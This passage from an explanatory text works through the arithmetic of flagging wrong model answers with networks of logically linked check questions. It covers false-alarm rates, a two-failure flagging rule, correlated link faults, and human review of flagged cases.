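Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong. A tester attaches five links to each answer, and each link fails by mistake 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one link fails on a right answer is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so the web flags about 204 of the 900 right answers. If it also flags 50 of the 100 wrong answers, the same half as in the earlier illustration with coherent errors, then about one in five of the 254 flags marks a wrong answer.

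Better links would help a lot. If each link wrongly failed only 1% of the time, the web would flag 44 correct answers, and more than half of its flags would mark wrong answers.

The tester could instead require two failed links. A right answer has only a 2.3% chance of failing at least two of the five by mistake, so false alarms drop from 204 to 20. The effect on wrong answers depends on how their failures are distributed. If every wrong answer has the same chance of failing each link, that chance must be about 13% for a one-link rule to catch half of them, and few will fail a second link. But if half of the wrong answers are coherent errors that break no links, and the rest fail each link 60% of the time, most of the errors caught by one link will also fail a second.

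| Wrong answers | Failed links required | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that mark an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely to fail a link | 1 | 50 | 204 | 20% |
| All equally likely to fail a link | 2 | 13 | 20 | 39% |
| Half coherent, half fail often | 1 | 49 | 204 | 20% |
| Half coherent, half fail often | 2 | 46 | 20 | 69% |

Requiring two failures therefore works well if isolated errors break many links, but misses more of them if they break few. The rule also depends on links being faulty independently of one another. If one false assumption in the question generator made all five links fail together on 5% of right answers, the web would flag 45 right answers under either rule.

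These figures leave out cases where the link is sound but a right answer fails the check because the answer linked to it is wrong. For example, the composer's correct age can conflict with a wrong death year.

A person or an outside source should settle a flagged case whenever acting on a false alarm would do harm. Even when only one in five flagged answers is wrong, a reviewer would check about five answers for each error found, compared with ten if she chose answers at random. She should check the link first, because judging whether "died in Paris" implies "died in France" takes no knowledge of the composer. If the link is faulty, she can remove it from every web that uses it. If it is sound, she may be able to use a reference book to find which answer is wrong, though not for a forecast about 2030.

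Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. A tester can check links in a similar way, by applying them to true answers on a subject with an answer key. A sound link never fails on true answers, so any link that fails is faulty. If none of 200 randomly chosen links fails, the rate of mistaken failures is probably below 1.5%, at least for links of the same kind on similar subjects.
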